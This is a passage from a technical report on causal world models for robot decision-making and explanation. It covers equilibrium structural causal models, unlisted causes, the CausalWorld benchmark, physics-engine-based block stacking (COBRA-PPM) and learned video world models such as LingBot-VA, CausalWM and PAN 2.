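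Rare contacts are also hard to discover. Wang and colleagues score each edge by averaging a measure over all recorded steps. If two objects touch in 1% of steps, and the measure is 0.5 during contact and zero otherwise, the average is 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the method would drop the edge, even though that edge accounts for every collision.

Kori and Russo represent relations between objects as variables. In their example of a tabletop with a red and a blue block, one variable can record whether the red block is leaning on the blue one. An equation can then use the blue block's position only when the two are in contact. This makes explanations easier to understand, because they can include reasons such as "the blocks were touching".

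Treating relations between objects as variables creates two problems. First, the number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of objects. Second, Kori and Russo compute each relation from the two objects' own states, so the relation adds no information beyond those states. A test of whether contact improves a prediction when all the positions and shapes are known will therefore find no improvement, and contact will get no arrow. To include the arrow, the modeller would have to add it by hand or leave the exact positions out of the test.

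### Forces that act both ways at once

Two touching blocks push on each other at the same moment, but all the causal models described so far exclude cycles within a time step. The usual workaround is to shorten the step and let each block's current state affect the other's next state. Suppose a robot pushes a block into another at half a metre per second. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the first block can move 5 mm into the second before the second responds. Steps of 10 microseconds reduce the overlap to 0.005 mm, but one second of pushing then takes 100,000 steps, and a learned model's errors can compound at each step.

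Physics describes such systems with differential equations, which give the rate of change of every variable at each instant. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, worked out when we can turn these into an SCM. Their SCM describes where the system comes to rest, so it needs no time steps:

1. Write the rate of change of each variable as a function of the variables that affect it.
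2. Set every rate to zero, since nothing changes at rest.
3. Solve each variable's own equation for that variable. The result is its structural equation.
4. To intervene on a variable, replace its equation with a constant. Physically, this means holding the variable at that value until everything else settles.

Take two small blocks on an oiled track between walls 90 cm apart. Identical springs join the left wall to the first block, the first block to the second, and the second block to the right wall. At rest, each block sits midway between its neighbours:

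x₁ := x₂ / 2

x₂ := (x₁ + 90) / 2

The only solution is x₁ = 30 and x₂ = 60. Holding the second block at 80 cm makes the first settle at 40 cm, and holding the first at 40 cm makes the second settle at 65 cm. The graph has a cycle because each block affects the other, but the SCM still gives the right answer for both interventions.

The derivation requires the system to settle under every intervention of interest, and at the same point wherever it started. A pendulum without friction fails the first requirement. A block on an ordinary table fails the second, because friction holds it wherever the robot leaves it. The SCM also doesn't describe how the system moves before it settles, so it can't predict whether the first block will swing past 40 cm and knock something over.

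Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2019), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, show that some systems have no adequate SCM for their resting states. Their main example is an enzyme reaction, but two identical water tanks joined by a pipe show the same difficulty. If the tanks contain 10 litres between them, water flows until each holds 5. If somebody keeps either tank at 3 litres by adding or draining water, the other also ends at 3.

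An SCM can't reproduce all three facts. To get the two interventions right, its equations must be x₁ := x₂ and x₂ := x₁. Without an intervention, any pair of equal amounts satisfies these equations, so they don't determine the value of 5 litres. That value also depends on the total staying at 10 litres, which is true only while nobody adds or drains water.

Their alternative, a causal constraints model, lists for each constraint the interventions under which it still holds. For the tanks, "the amounts are equal" holds unless somebody controls both tanks, and "the total is 10" holds only if nobody controls either. This gives the right answer in all three cases. However, the model drops the rule that each variable has one equation of its own, and causal chains and independence tests both depend on that rule.

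### Objects and causes that nobody listed

New objects of a familiar kind are the easier problem. If all balls obey the same equations, a model can apply those equations to another ball, so Li and colleagues share their network's parameters between objects. A model with one named variable per property can't be extended this way. When Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro moved from stacking cubes to dropping spheres into bowls and glasses, they had to write a new list of eight variables and train on 800,000 new simulated samples. Cannizzaro and colleagues object that the cube model has no variables for the number of blocks or their physical properties, so any change in the task requires retraining.

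Kori and Russo's definition of a causal world model lets the set of objects change over time. They warn against assuming that someone has already specified the right variables. Their definition still assumes that every relevant common cause appears in the recorded data or among the factors the model infers. A new block can therefore arrive on the table, but a hidden magnet underneath it would violate the assumption.

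Feng and colleagues let the list of state variables grow. When their agent starts a new task, the program can add variables to the hidden state and adjust the network to supply their values, while preserving what the agent learned for earlier tasks. Variables are added only between tasks, so the agent has to know that the task has changed. Each new variable is also only a number in a network, and someone has to find out what it represents before it can appear in an explanation.

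An unlisted cause is worse, because a closed model attributes its effects to the causes it does list. Suppose the corridor floor is covered in oil, but the robot's model includes only wet and dry floors. The robot drives slowly and arrives late ten times in a row. In the model, a slow trip is late with probability 0.3 on a wet floor and 0.2 on a dry one. If the floor stays the same throughout, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "wet" from 0.3 to 0.96, even though the floor is oily. The model still gives the next slow trip a 70% chance of arriving on time.

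The shift matrices of Ceriscioli and Mohan only move probability between values that a variable already has, so they can make wet floors more common but can't introduce oily floors.

The robot could detect that something is wrong, because its model gives ten late trips in a row a probability of about two in a million. A program that tracked the probability of each run of late trips could raise an alarm long before the tenth. It could not identify the oil, however, because the model has no variable for it.

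### Evidence from the CausalWorld benchmark

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated environment with nearly all of these features. A robot with three fingers moves blocks to build a given shape. Each action consists of nine continuous numbers, such as the target positions of the joints. The reward is the share of the target shape that the blocks fill. One mode describes the scene with a list of numbers whose length changes with the number of blocks, so a model with a fixed-length list can't cover all the tasks.

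The user can intervene on almost anything, including gravity, friction, and the size, mass and colour of each block. Each variable has two separate ranges, one intended for training and the other for testing. For example, blocks weigh 15 to 45 grams in the training range and 45 to 100 grams in the testing range. The user can therefore change only the mass and see how much worse an agent does.

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents with three standard model-free methods on four tasks. With enough experience, the methods could push, lift and move a single block, but none could stack two, even with a reward that the researchers had designed by hand to guide the agents. Stacking scores stayed below 0.5, which indicates that the agents had learned only to push the lower block into place. When every variable changed at random between episodes, the agents rarely learned anything, even after 100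 million steps.

This is limited evidence about causal models, because the agents had no world model and the results date from 2020. The jump in difficulty from one block to two fits the argument about contact, but stacking also needs more planning and finer control than pushing, and the experiment doesn't separate these from the effect of contact.

Later work on the benchmark has focused on robustness. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an agent on the simulator's list of features, then tests it with the benchmark's 12 evaluation protocols, which draw chosen variables from the training or testing ranges. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) studies how interventions and the order of training affect what an agent can transfer to new tasks. It introduces the agent to the environment gradually and doesn't try to identify a causal representation.

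The protocols test whether an agent can cope with changes such as a heavier block or a rougher floor. They can't test how it copes with a cause that nobody listed, because every possible change is a setting in the simulator. A simulated benchmark is itself a closed model, so evidence about open environments has to come from other sources.

### When a coarse model is enough

A model needs only enough detail for the decision it supports. Splitting one value of a variable into two improves a single decision only if the best action differs between them. In the corridor, a sensor that distinguishes wet from dry floors raises the chance of arriving on time from 0.77 to 0.84. Suppose it could also recognise the thin films on which fast trips always succeed, and slow trips still succeed with probability 0.7 on every wet floor. The chance would then be

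0.7 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.7 = 0.849.

The finer variable is worth less than one percentage point. For the robot without a sensor, it is worth nothing on a single trip.

Placement error also smooths out thresholds. Cannizzaro and colleagues' simulated robot places blocks with a typical error of about 1.6 cm. When it aims for a 2 cm overhang with the 6 cm block, the block tips with probability 0.27. When it aims for 4 cm, the probability is 0.73. Between these targets, the probability rises smoothly instead of jumping at 3 cm. Binning the robot's target position therefore introduces less error than binning the block's actual position.

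Coarse models have some practical support. The follow-up to the cube-stacking study, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), uses a similar learned network to correct actions before they fail. This reduced the error rate for stacking one cube by 97%. With three cubes, the method can also trace a likely failure to an earlier placement. In one demonstration, a real robot put a lower cube slightly further to the left so that the finished stack would stand despite errors in later placements.

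Feng and colleagues' definition keeps only the state variables that directly affect the reward and the direct causes of those variables one step earlier. It would therefore leave out a cause that acts through two intermediate variables, such as rain that wets a floor on which a robot later slips. That may be acceptable for the next decision, but a planner that looks further ahead needs to account for the rain. In practice, their program learns which parts of the hidden state help to predict the reward instead of applying the definition directly.

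Explanations can rely on an even less exact model. Madumal and colleagues say that their equations only have to be good enough to explain particular cases. An explanation with 36 pose numbers would be too hard to follow. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method, the intervals make the explanation possible. When a cube falls, their program starts from the intervals that describe the failed attempt. It changes one variable at a time, then two, and so on, until it finds a combination whose predicted chance of success is above a chosen threshold. The program then states the difference between the two combinations in a sentence, for instance that the robot released the top cube from too great a height and too far to the right. The search is simple because the number of combinations is finite.

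The intervals can make this advice imprecise. If a cube was 2.6 cm off centre and the outermost interval runs from 1.8 to 3 cm, the program may recommend moving it a whole interval closer to the centre when 2 mm would have been enough. The advice still works, and this kind of explanation is wrong only if the success threshold is so low that the program accepts the interval in which the cube fell.

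These arguments justify discrete values much better than they justify a fixed list of variables. We can estimate the error from a coarse value by splitting it and recalculating, as with the thin film of water. We can't do the same for a missing cause, because the model contains nothing to split. In the operators' logs without the floor, the wrong speed looked 12 percentage points better than the right one, and finer measurements of speed and arrival would not have revealed the mistake.

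An explanation should be short to be readable, but the model behind it doesn't have to be small. A robot could use the exact position, size and mass of every block to predict that a tower will fall, and still tell its operator only that the top cube is too far to the right.

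## Combining causal models with physics simulators and learned world models

To predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, a causal model needs an equation that covers contact, friction and tipping. Physics engines, the programs that move objects in games and robot simulators, already contain such equations. One way to fill the gaps in discrete models is therefore to put a physics engine inside the causal model. The other is to learn the dynamics from video or sensor data and add causal structure. With a physics engine, someone still has to list the objects and supply their properties. A learned model can start from camera images, but its internal variables are usually unlabeled.

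### A physics engine as a structural equation

An equation in an SCM doesn't have to be a formula, because any program that computes an effect from its causes will do. Cannizzaro and colleagues, who later renamed their block-stacking system COBRA-PPM, use the physics engine PyBullet for the step from one tower to the next. In simplified form, their model of one placement is:

- Observed positions := true positions + sensor error
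- Landing position := intended position + placement error
- Next tower := PyBullet(true tower, landing position)

Only the sensor and placement errors are random. Each follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.47 cm for the sensor and 1.57 cm for the placement. The researchers estimated these figures beforehand from 250 random towers and 250 trial placements. Given the errors, PyBullet computes how every block moves and turns.

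The physics engine handles continuous positions and tipping thresholds without dividing them into bins. It also handles blocks that push on each other at the same moment, because it computes the contact forces internally. The causal graph has one arrow from the old tower to the new one, so it contains no cycle.

To place a block, the program works as follows:

1. It lays a 5 × 5 grid of candidate positions over the top block.
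2. For each candidate, it draws 50 samples of the errors and runs PyBullet on each. The results give an estimate of the probability that the tower will stand.
3. It discards candidates with a probability below 0.8, along with any that are more than 0.2 below the best.
4. It aims for the average of the remaining positions.

This takes about 1,250 short simulations per block. Averaging the positions is sensible because 50 samples estimate a probability of 0.8 only to within about six percentage points, so the top candidate may have scored highest by chance.

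Suppose two 7.5 cm cubes are stacked with the second 3.5 cm to the right of the first. The tower tips if the combined centre of mass of the cubes above the first is more than 3.75 cm to the right of the first cube's centre. If the robot aims a third cube at the centre of the second, a placement error of more than 0.5 cm to the right tips the tower. Counting only left-right errors, the chance of a fall is 38%. If the robot aims 1.6 cm further left, the third cube acts as a counterweight, and the chance drops to 18%. Aiming even further left makes the third cube more likely to tip off the second.

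### How well the block stacking worked

Cannizzaro and colleagues tested the method on 50 random two-block towers in simulation, with ten attempts to add a third block to each. The tower stood in 471 of the 500 attempts (94.2%), compared with 372 (74.4%) for a simple rule that always aims at the centre of the top block. Without placement error, the method succeeded 50 times out of 50 and the simple rule 35 times out of 50.

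Those 15 failures of the simple rule are surprising. Placing a cube exactly over the second one keeps the combined centre of mass above the same point, so a tower that stood before should still stand. The towers that fell were probably so close to tipping that a slight sensor error or a jolt toppled them.

In a separate test, the model predicted whether each of 1,000 random three-block towers would stand, and 88.6% of its predictions were correct. The researchers chose the cut-off for predicting "stable" using results on the same towers, so accuracy on new towers might be slightly lower.

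Both tests used a second simulator, Gazebo, in place of the real world. The results therefore show that one physics engine can predict another's outcomes, but they don't test assumptions the two share, such as perfectly rigid blocks. The team also ran the system on a real Toyota household robot without retuning it, but didn't report a success rate.

The error model understates horizontal error, a weakness that matters more outside the simulator. Its figure of 1.57 cm is the average of the errors measured in three directions, which were 1.79, 2.77 and 0.15 cm. The smallest error is vertical and has little effect on tipping, but it lowers the average. If the example's cubes were offset along the axis with the 2.77 cm error, the counterweight placement would fail 44% of the time instead of 18%.

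### Explaining a placement

The robot can give a good reason for its choice, because the program calculates a probability for every candidate. In the example, it could say, "I aimed left of centre because that gave the tower an 18% chance of falling, compared with 38% if I had aimed at the centre." The robot's decision is actually based on these probabilities, so the explanation reports its real reasons, although the probabilities may be inaccurate.

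Cannizzaro and colleagues leave counterfactual explanations to future work, but note that their kind of model is easy to extend to an SCM. Suppose the robot aims at the centre, the cube lands 1 cm too far right, and the tower falls. Pearl's three steps then give an answer:

1. Infer the noise. The placement error was 1 cm to the right.
2. Change the action to aiming 1.6 cm further left.
3. Rerun the engine with the same error. The combined centre of mass is now 3.2 cm to the right, within the limit of 3.75 cm, so the tower stands.

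This assumes that the gripper would have made the same error at the other target. With a new, independent error, the tower would have had an 82% chance of standing. The corridor example involved a similar choice between shared and separate noise, but here an engineer can investigate which assumption fits. A badly calibrated camera would cause similar errors at nearby targets, whereas a trembling gripper would not.

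The method depends on an accurate list of the blocks, including each one's position, size and mass. The tests used printed markers to locate the blocks. If one block contained a hidden weight, PyBullet would simulate the tower with the wrong mass, and the explanation would be wrong too. The program also handles only single-column towers and picks the best position for the next block without considering later blocks.

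### Two senses of "causal"

Many learned world models have "causal" in their names, but the word has two meanings. So far, this report has used it to refer to cause and effect. In signal processing and neural network research, a "causal" model's output at any moment depends only on the present and the past.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mostly use the second meaning in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*. Their system, LingBot-VA, is a robot controller built on a video generator. It processes video and actions as one sequence, and a "causal attention mask" prevents each part from using later parts. This makes it easy to add real camera images as they arrive. The paper also refers to "the causality between actions and visual dynamics", but it contains no causal graph and no method for separating causes from correlations.

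In the corridor, the two meanings of "causal" lead to different estimates. A program that reads the operators' logs in order, without looking ahead, is causal in the second sense. After reading that a trip was fast, it estimates an 85.9% chance of arriving on time. The chance when the speed is set to fast is 66%, and restricting the program to past data does nothing to correct the error.

Cause-and-effect reasoning may require using a later event to infer earlier conditions. For example, to work out whether a late trip would have been on time at low speed, we first infer from the late arrival that the floor was probably wet. A predictor given only information from before the arrival can't make that inference.

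Most world models predict the next state from an action, but LingBot-VA first predicts the next few video frames from past ones, then infers which actions would produce them. Because its training data are largely demonstrations, the predicted frames show what a demonstrator would probably have made happen next. LingBot-VA also has a forward mode, which predicts the result of the actions the robot is currently carrying out. An engineer could use this mode to predict the result of a different action, but the prediction would be least reliable for actions that demonstrators rarely took.

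A robot can still copy competent behaviour very well without a model of why that behaviour works. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 92.9% of the time in fixed scenes and 91.6% in randomised ones, compared with 88.7% and 87.0% for the next-best method.

### Predicting motion and geometry before images

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWM*, intend the cause-and-effect meaning. Their model, from the company Aether AI, predicts video of robots and hands moving objects. It generates its prediction in three stages:

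1. Optical flow, which records how each point in the image will move.
2. Pointmaps, which give the three-dimensional position of each point.
3. The video itself.

Each stage uses the results of the earlier ones, and a mask prevents information from flowing back to them. Existing vision networks extract the flow and geometry from ordinary videos, so nobody has to label the videos by hand. The team collected about 31,000 hours of video and kept roughly 20,000.

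The order in which the model calculates the stages doesn't match the order of causes. When a gripper pushes a bottle, the bottle's movement through space causes both the optical flow and the new image. If an engineer edits the flow so that the bottle goes left, the model may produce a convincing video of that, but in a real kitchen the engineer could change the flow only by moving the bottle or the camera. The model also has no variables for mass, friction or grip, which would explain the movement.

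Xu and colleagues fix a small set of variables in advance and impose an order on them, rather than trying to identify unknown causal factors from data. They list this fixed set as a limitation.

CausalWM scored 89.9 on the robot questions of PAI-Bench, a test of generated video, and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super scored 89.7. The difference is too small to mean much, particularly as the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit CausalWM. CausalWM also ranked first on TriWorldBench, which tests predictions from three cameras, with 66.04 points against 65.54 for the best rival they list. For that test, however, they fine-tuned a pretrained version on rendered videos of the robot's planned motion, which served as the intermediate stage. The score is therefore weak evidence that predicting flow and geometry first helps.

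Another result raises the same doubt. The model builds each stage by gradually removing noise. Cutting this process from 20 steps per stage to one made generation five times faster, and the PAI-Bench score rose from 86.5 to 88.8. If the final video depended heavily on accurate flow and geometry, we might expect calculating them much more crudely to do some harm. A comparison with the same model, trained on the same videos without the intermediate stages, would settle the question.

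The stages help engineers find faults. If the predicted bottle passes through the edge of a drawer, they can check whether the motion or the geometry went wrong first. This explains only errors in prediction, since CausalWM makes no decisions of its own.

### Futures that look alike but end differently

A model can also produce realistic images yet be useless for choosing actions. For the first second of a trip, the corridor robot's camera records almost the same images at either speed. A network trained to predict images may therefore give the two futures nearly the same internal state, although one is much more likely to end in a late arrival. Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this "counterfactual collapse" in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*.

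Their remedy changes the training and leaves the planner alone:

1. The network summarises the history so far in a belief state.
2. From that state, it imagines the results of up to 64 different action sequences, each eight steps long, without any new observations.
3. A simulator supplies the true outcome of each sequence, such as where a hidden object ended up.
4. Training pulls together the internal states of futures with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. It concentrates on pairs that look alike but end differently.

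They tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the camera doesn't show everything. When pushing a partly hidden object, the success rate rose from 65.1% for the best existing method to 74.6%. In a maze whose corridors look alike, it rose from 67.3% to 78.9%. In a kitchen task where early mistakes affect later steps, the share of failures caused by plans that worked only in the model's predictions fell from 18.4% to 9.7%.

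Some of this gain may come from the extra information. Only the new method received the simulator's outcome labels, and Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they haven't run the comparison that would separate the effect of the labels from that of the method. A variant that keeps the labels but picks the contrasting pairs at random scored 68.1% on the pushing task, 3 points above the best competing method. This suggests that most of the 9.5-point improvement depends on choosing the difficult pairs. A real robot would have to get its labels from object trackers, touch sensors or people.

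They also propose a test for any world model, which measures how often two futures with different outcomes are further apart in the model's internal state than two with the same outcome. Chance is 0.5, the best rival method scored about 0.7, and the new method scored about 0.85. Among the five rival methods, those with higher scores tended to plan more successfully, though five is a small sample.

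"Counterfactual" here means comparing possible actions before choosing one, which is Pearl's second level. The method doesn't infer the noise behind a trip that has already happened. Zhou and Zhang say they don't claim to learn a structural causal model.

### Text for events, video for detail

*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng et al., 2026) divides prediction between two networks. Given a scene and an action, a large language model writes a description of what will happen, including the objects involved, the timing of events and the camera movement. A video generator then fills in the appearance and the details of motion.

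To test whether PAN 2 can follow a plan, the researchers wrote 100 plans for everyday chores, with three to six steps each. A typical plan is to turn right, pick up a hammer, turn back and put the hammer in a box. PAN 2 carried out 75.1% of the steps correctly but completed only 34.0% of the plans without a mistake, which was still the highest rate among the six models compared.

The gap between step accuracy and full-plan completion arises mostly because errors compound across steps. The plans average 4.56 steps, and if each step succeeded independently with probability 0.751, about 0.751^4.56 = 27% of plans would succeed. The actual completion rate is somewhat higher, probably because failures cluster in the harder plans. Chen and colleagues estimate from a curve fitted to all six models that raising step accuracy to 90% would raise full-plan completion to about two-thirds.

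Every plan in the test was designed to work, so we don't know how often PAN 2 would show a bad plan failing. This limits its use for choosing between plans. Suppose half of an agent's candidate plans are good, and bad plans always fail in the simulation. Good plans still fail there 66% of the time, so a plan that fails in the simulation has a 0.66 / (0.66 + 1) = 40% chance of being good. An agent that rejected the plan and explained, "I simulated it and it failed," would be giving its true reason, but the simulated failure would be poor evidence that the plan would fail in the real world.

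Without the language model, PAN 2 completed 8.7% of steps and no plans. When the language model only put the request into the right format, PAN 2 completed 70.7% of steps and 27.8% of plans. Most of the benefit therefore came from a clear text description of the events, and a smaller part from instructions to reason about them.

Text can also include facts that no image shows. In one demonstration, a ball is inside a tube with a blue cap and a red cap that is glued shut. The researchers gave PAN 2 the fact about the glue but withheld it from the agent that was trying to get the ball out. The agent tried the red cap first, misread a simulated video and concluded that the cap had come off. It removed the blue cap on its sixth attempt. Partway through, it could have honestly explained that it was shaking the tube because the red cap was off, even though that cap was still on.

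In a longer demonstration, an agent cooked pasta in an imaginary kitchen over 19 actions. A text memory tracked where things were, but the video generator received only the last frame of each clip, so a two-burner stove turned into a four-burner one.

Chen and colleagues also describe PAN 2 as answering "what if?" questions. They simulated an egg falling from three heights onto ten surfaces, and the egg mostly broke, bounced or stayed whole as one would expect. The language model determined the outcome in most cases. Each video shows a new egg under new conditions, so these videos too are predictions about interventions.

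### What a learned simulator still lacks

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from an AI company, sorts world models by what they produce. A renderer produces images, a simulator produces the state of the world, and a planner produces actions. PyBullet is a simulator in this sense, and LingBot-VA is a planner built on a renderer. CausalWM and PAN 2 are mainly renderers, although CausalWM's pointmaps and PAN 2's text contain part of the state. The essay argues that the simulator is the most important of the three because images and the consequences of actions follow from the state.

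However, a state isn't automatically a causal model. Kori and Russo identify which parts of a world model can be determined from data and what is missing when the state is learned.

The first gap in learned world models is the lack of named variables. Even under favourable assumptions, data may determine a learned state only up to a transformation that mixes its numbers. Suppose a block is at 10 cm and moves at 4 cm per second. One network stores 10 and 4, while another stores their sum, 14, and their difference, 6. Both can make the same predictions. But if an engineer mistakes the second network's first number for the position and raises it from 14 to 16, the block's position becomes 11 cm and its speed becomes 5 cm per second. Stronger assumptions can rule out such mixing, but a person still has to find out what each number represents.

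Without names, it is also unclear what an intervention should change. Kori and Russo require each action to affect matching parts of any two models that we want to treat as equivalent. Otherwise, two models could make the same predictions about everything seen so far but predict different effects of pushing the red block. PAN 2 partly avoids this problem because it describes facts in words, so an engineer can change "glued shut" to "loose" and run the simulation again. But the language model then writes a new description and the video generator makes a new clip, so nothing guarantees that the rest of the world stays the same, whereas an intervention in an SCM leaves the other equations unchanged.

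Valid counterfactuals are harder still, because they must hold fixed the noise in the event that happened. A rollout with fresh noise describes a different trip. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists counterfactual reasoning among the uses of explicit world models, and many papers use the term similarly. Reusing a video generator's random numbers doesn't hold the real event's noise fixed, because training the generator on ordinary videos doesn't make those numbers correspond to the gust of wind or the slip of a wheel during it.

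*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (2026) borrows the term "abduction" from the first step of Pearl's method for computing counterfactuals, but its guarantees are weaker. Pearl's abduction starts from what actually happened, whereas this paper's network infers objects, their changes and their relations from future states that it has predicted. The method improved accuracy by 16.8% over its base model, V-JEPA 2, on CLEVRER, a set of questions about colliding objects.

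*Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines a causal world model as a learned approximation of an SCM. It adds a training goal that the counterfactual outcome must match the observed one when the imagined action is the one the agent took. Every valid counterfactual model meets this condition, but so do all three noise models for the corridor. Each predicts that a fast trip that arrived late would have been late if fast, but they disagree about how likely that trip would have been to arrive on time if slow.

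### Which systems can explain a decision

The explanations available from each system depend on what a person can read in it and what they can change before running it again:

| System | What a person can read | What they can change | Explanation of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA-PPM | Position, size and mass of each block; stability of each placement | Any of these, and the intended position | Why the robot chose this placement; with an assumption about the errors, whether another would have worked |
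| LingBot-VA | Predicted video | The action, in forward mode | The result that the action was meant to produce |
| CausalWM | Flow, geometry and video | The instruction or the actions | None of its own; it can show another agent's expected results |
| Zhou and Zhang's model | Predicted rewards and values; outcomes if the outcome predictor is kept | The action sequence | Why one plan scored higher than another |
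| PAN 2 | Text and video | The text or the action | Which simulated result led an agent to choose a plan, if the agent used it to choose |

Zhou and Zhang's model ranks second to COBRA-PPM because its planner compares 512 action sequences and picks the one with the highest predicted score. These scores determine the choice, but they don't show why one plan scores higher, since each is computed from a list of unnamed numbers. The outcome predictor fills part of this gap and could support an explanation such as "I pushed from the left because the hidden block would otherwise end up out of reach."

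The two remedies could also work together, with a learned model turning camera images into a scene and a physics engine calculating what happens in it. An explanation could then refer to objects with names and positions, and an engineer could move an object and rerun the engine. Some of the parts exist, such as World Labs' model Marble, which generates three-dimensional scenes that include collision meshes, the surfaces a physics engine uses to detect contact. The company introduced a newer model, Atlas, in September 2026 and released it in November, according to its *Research & Insights* page.

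A collision mesh gives an object's shape but not its mass or friction, so the robot would have to estimate these by watching or handling the object, as Li and colleagues' 2020 model does for colliding balls. World Labs also warns that generated geometry can look right but have the wrong scale or surfaces that pass through each other, in which case the physics engine would produce nonsensical results.
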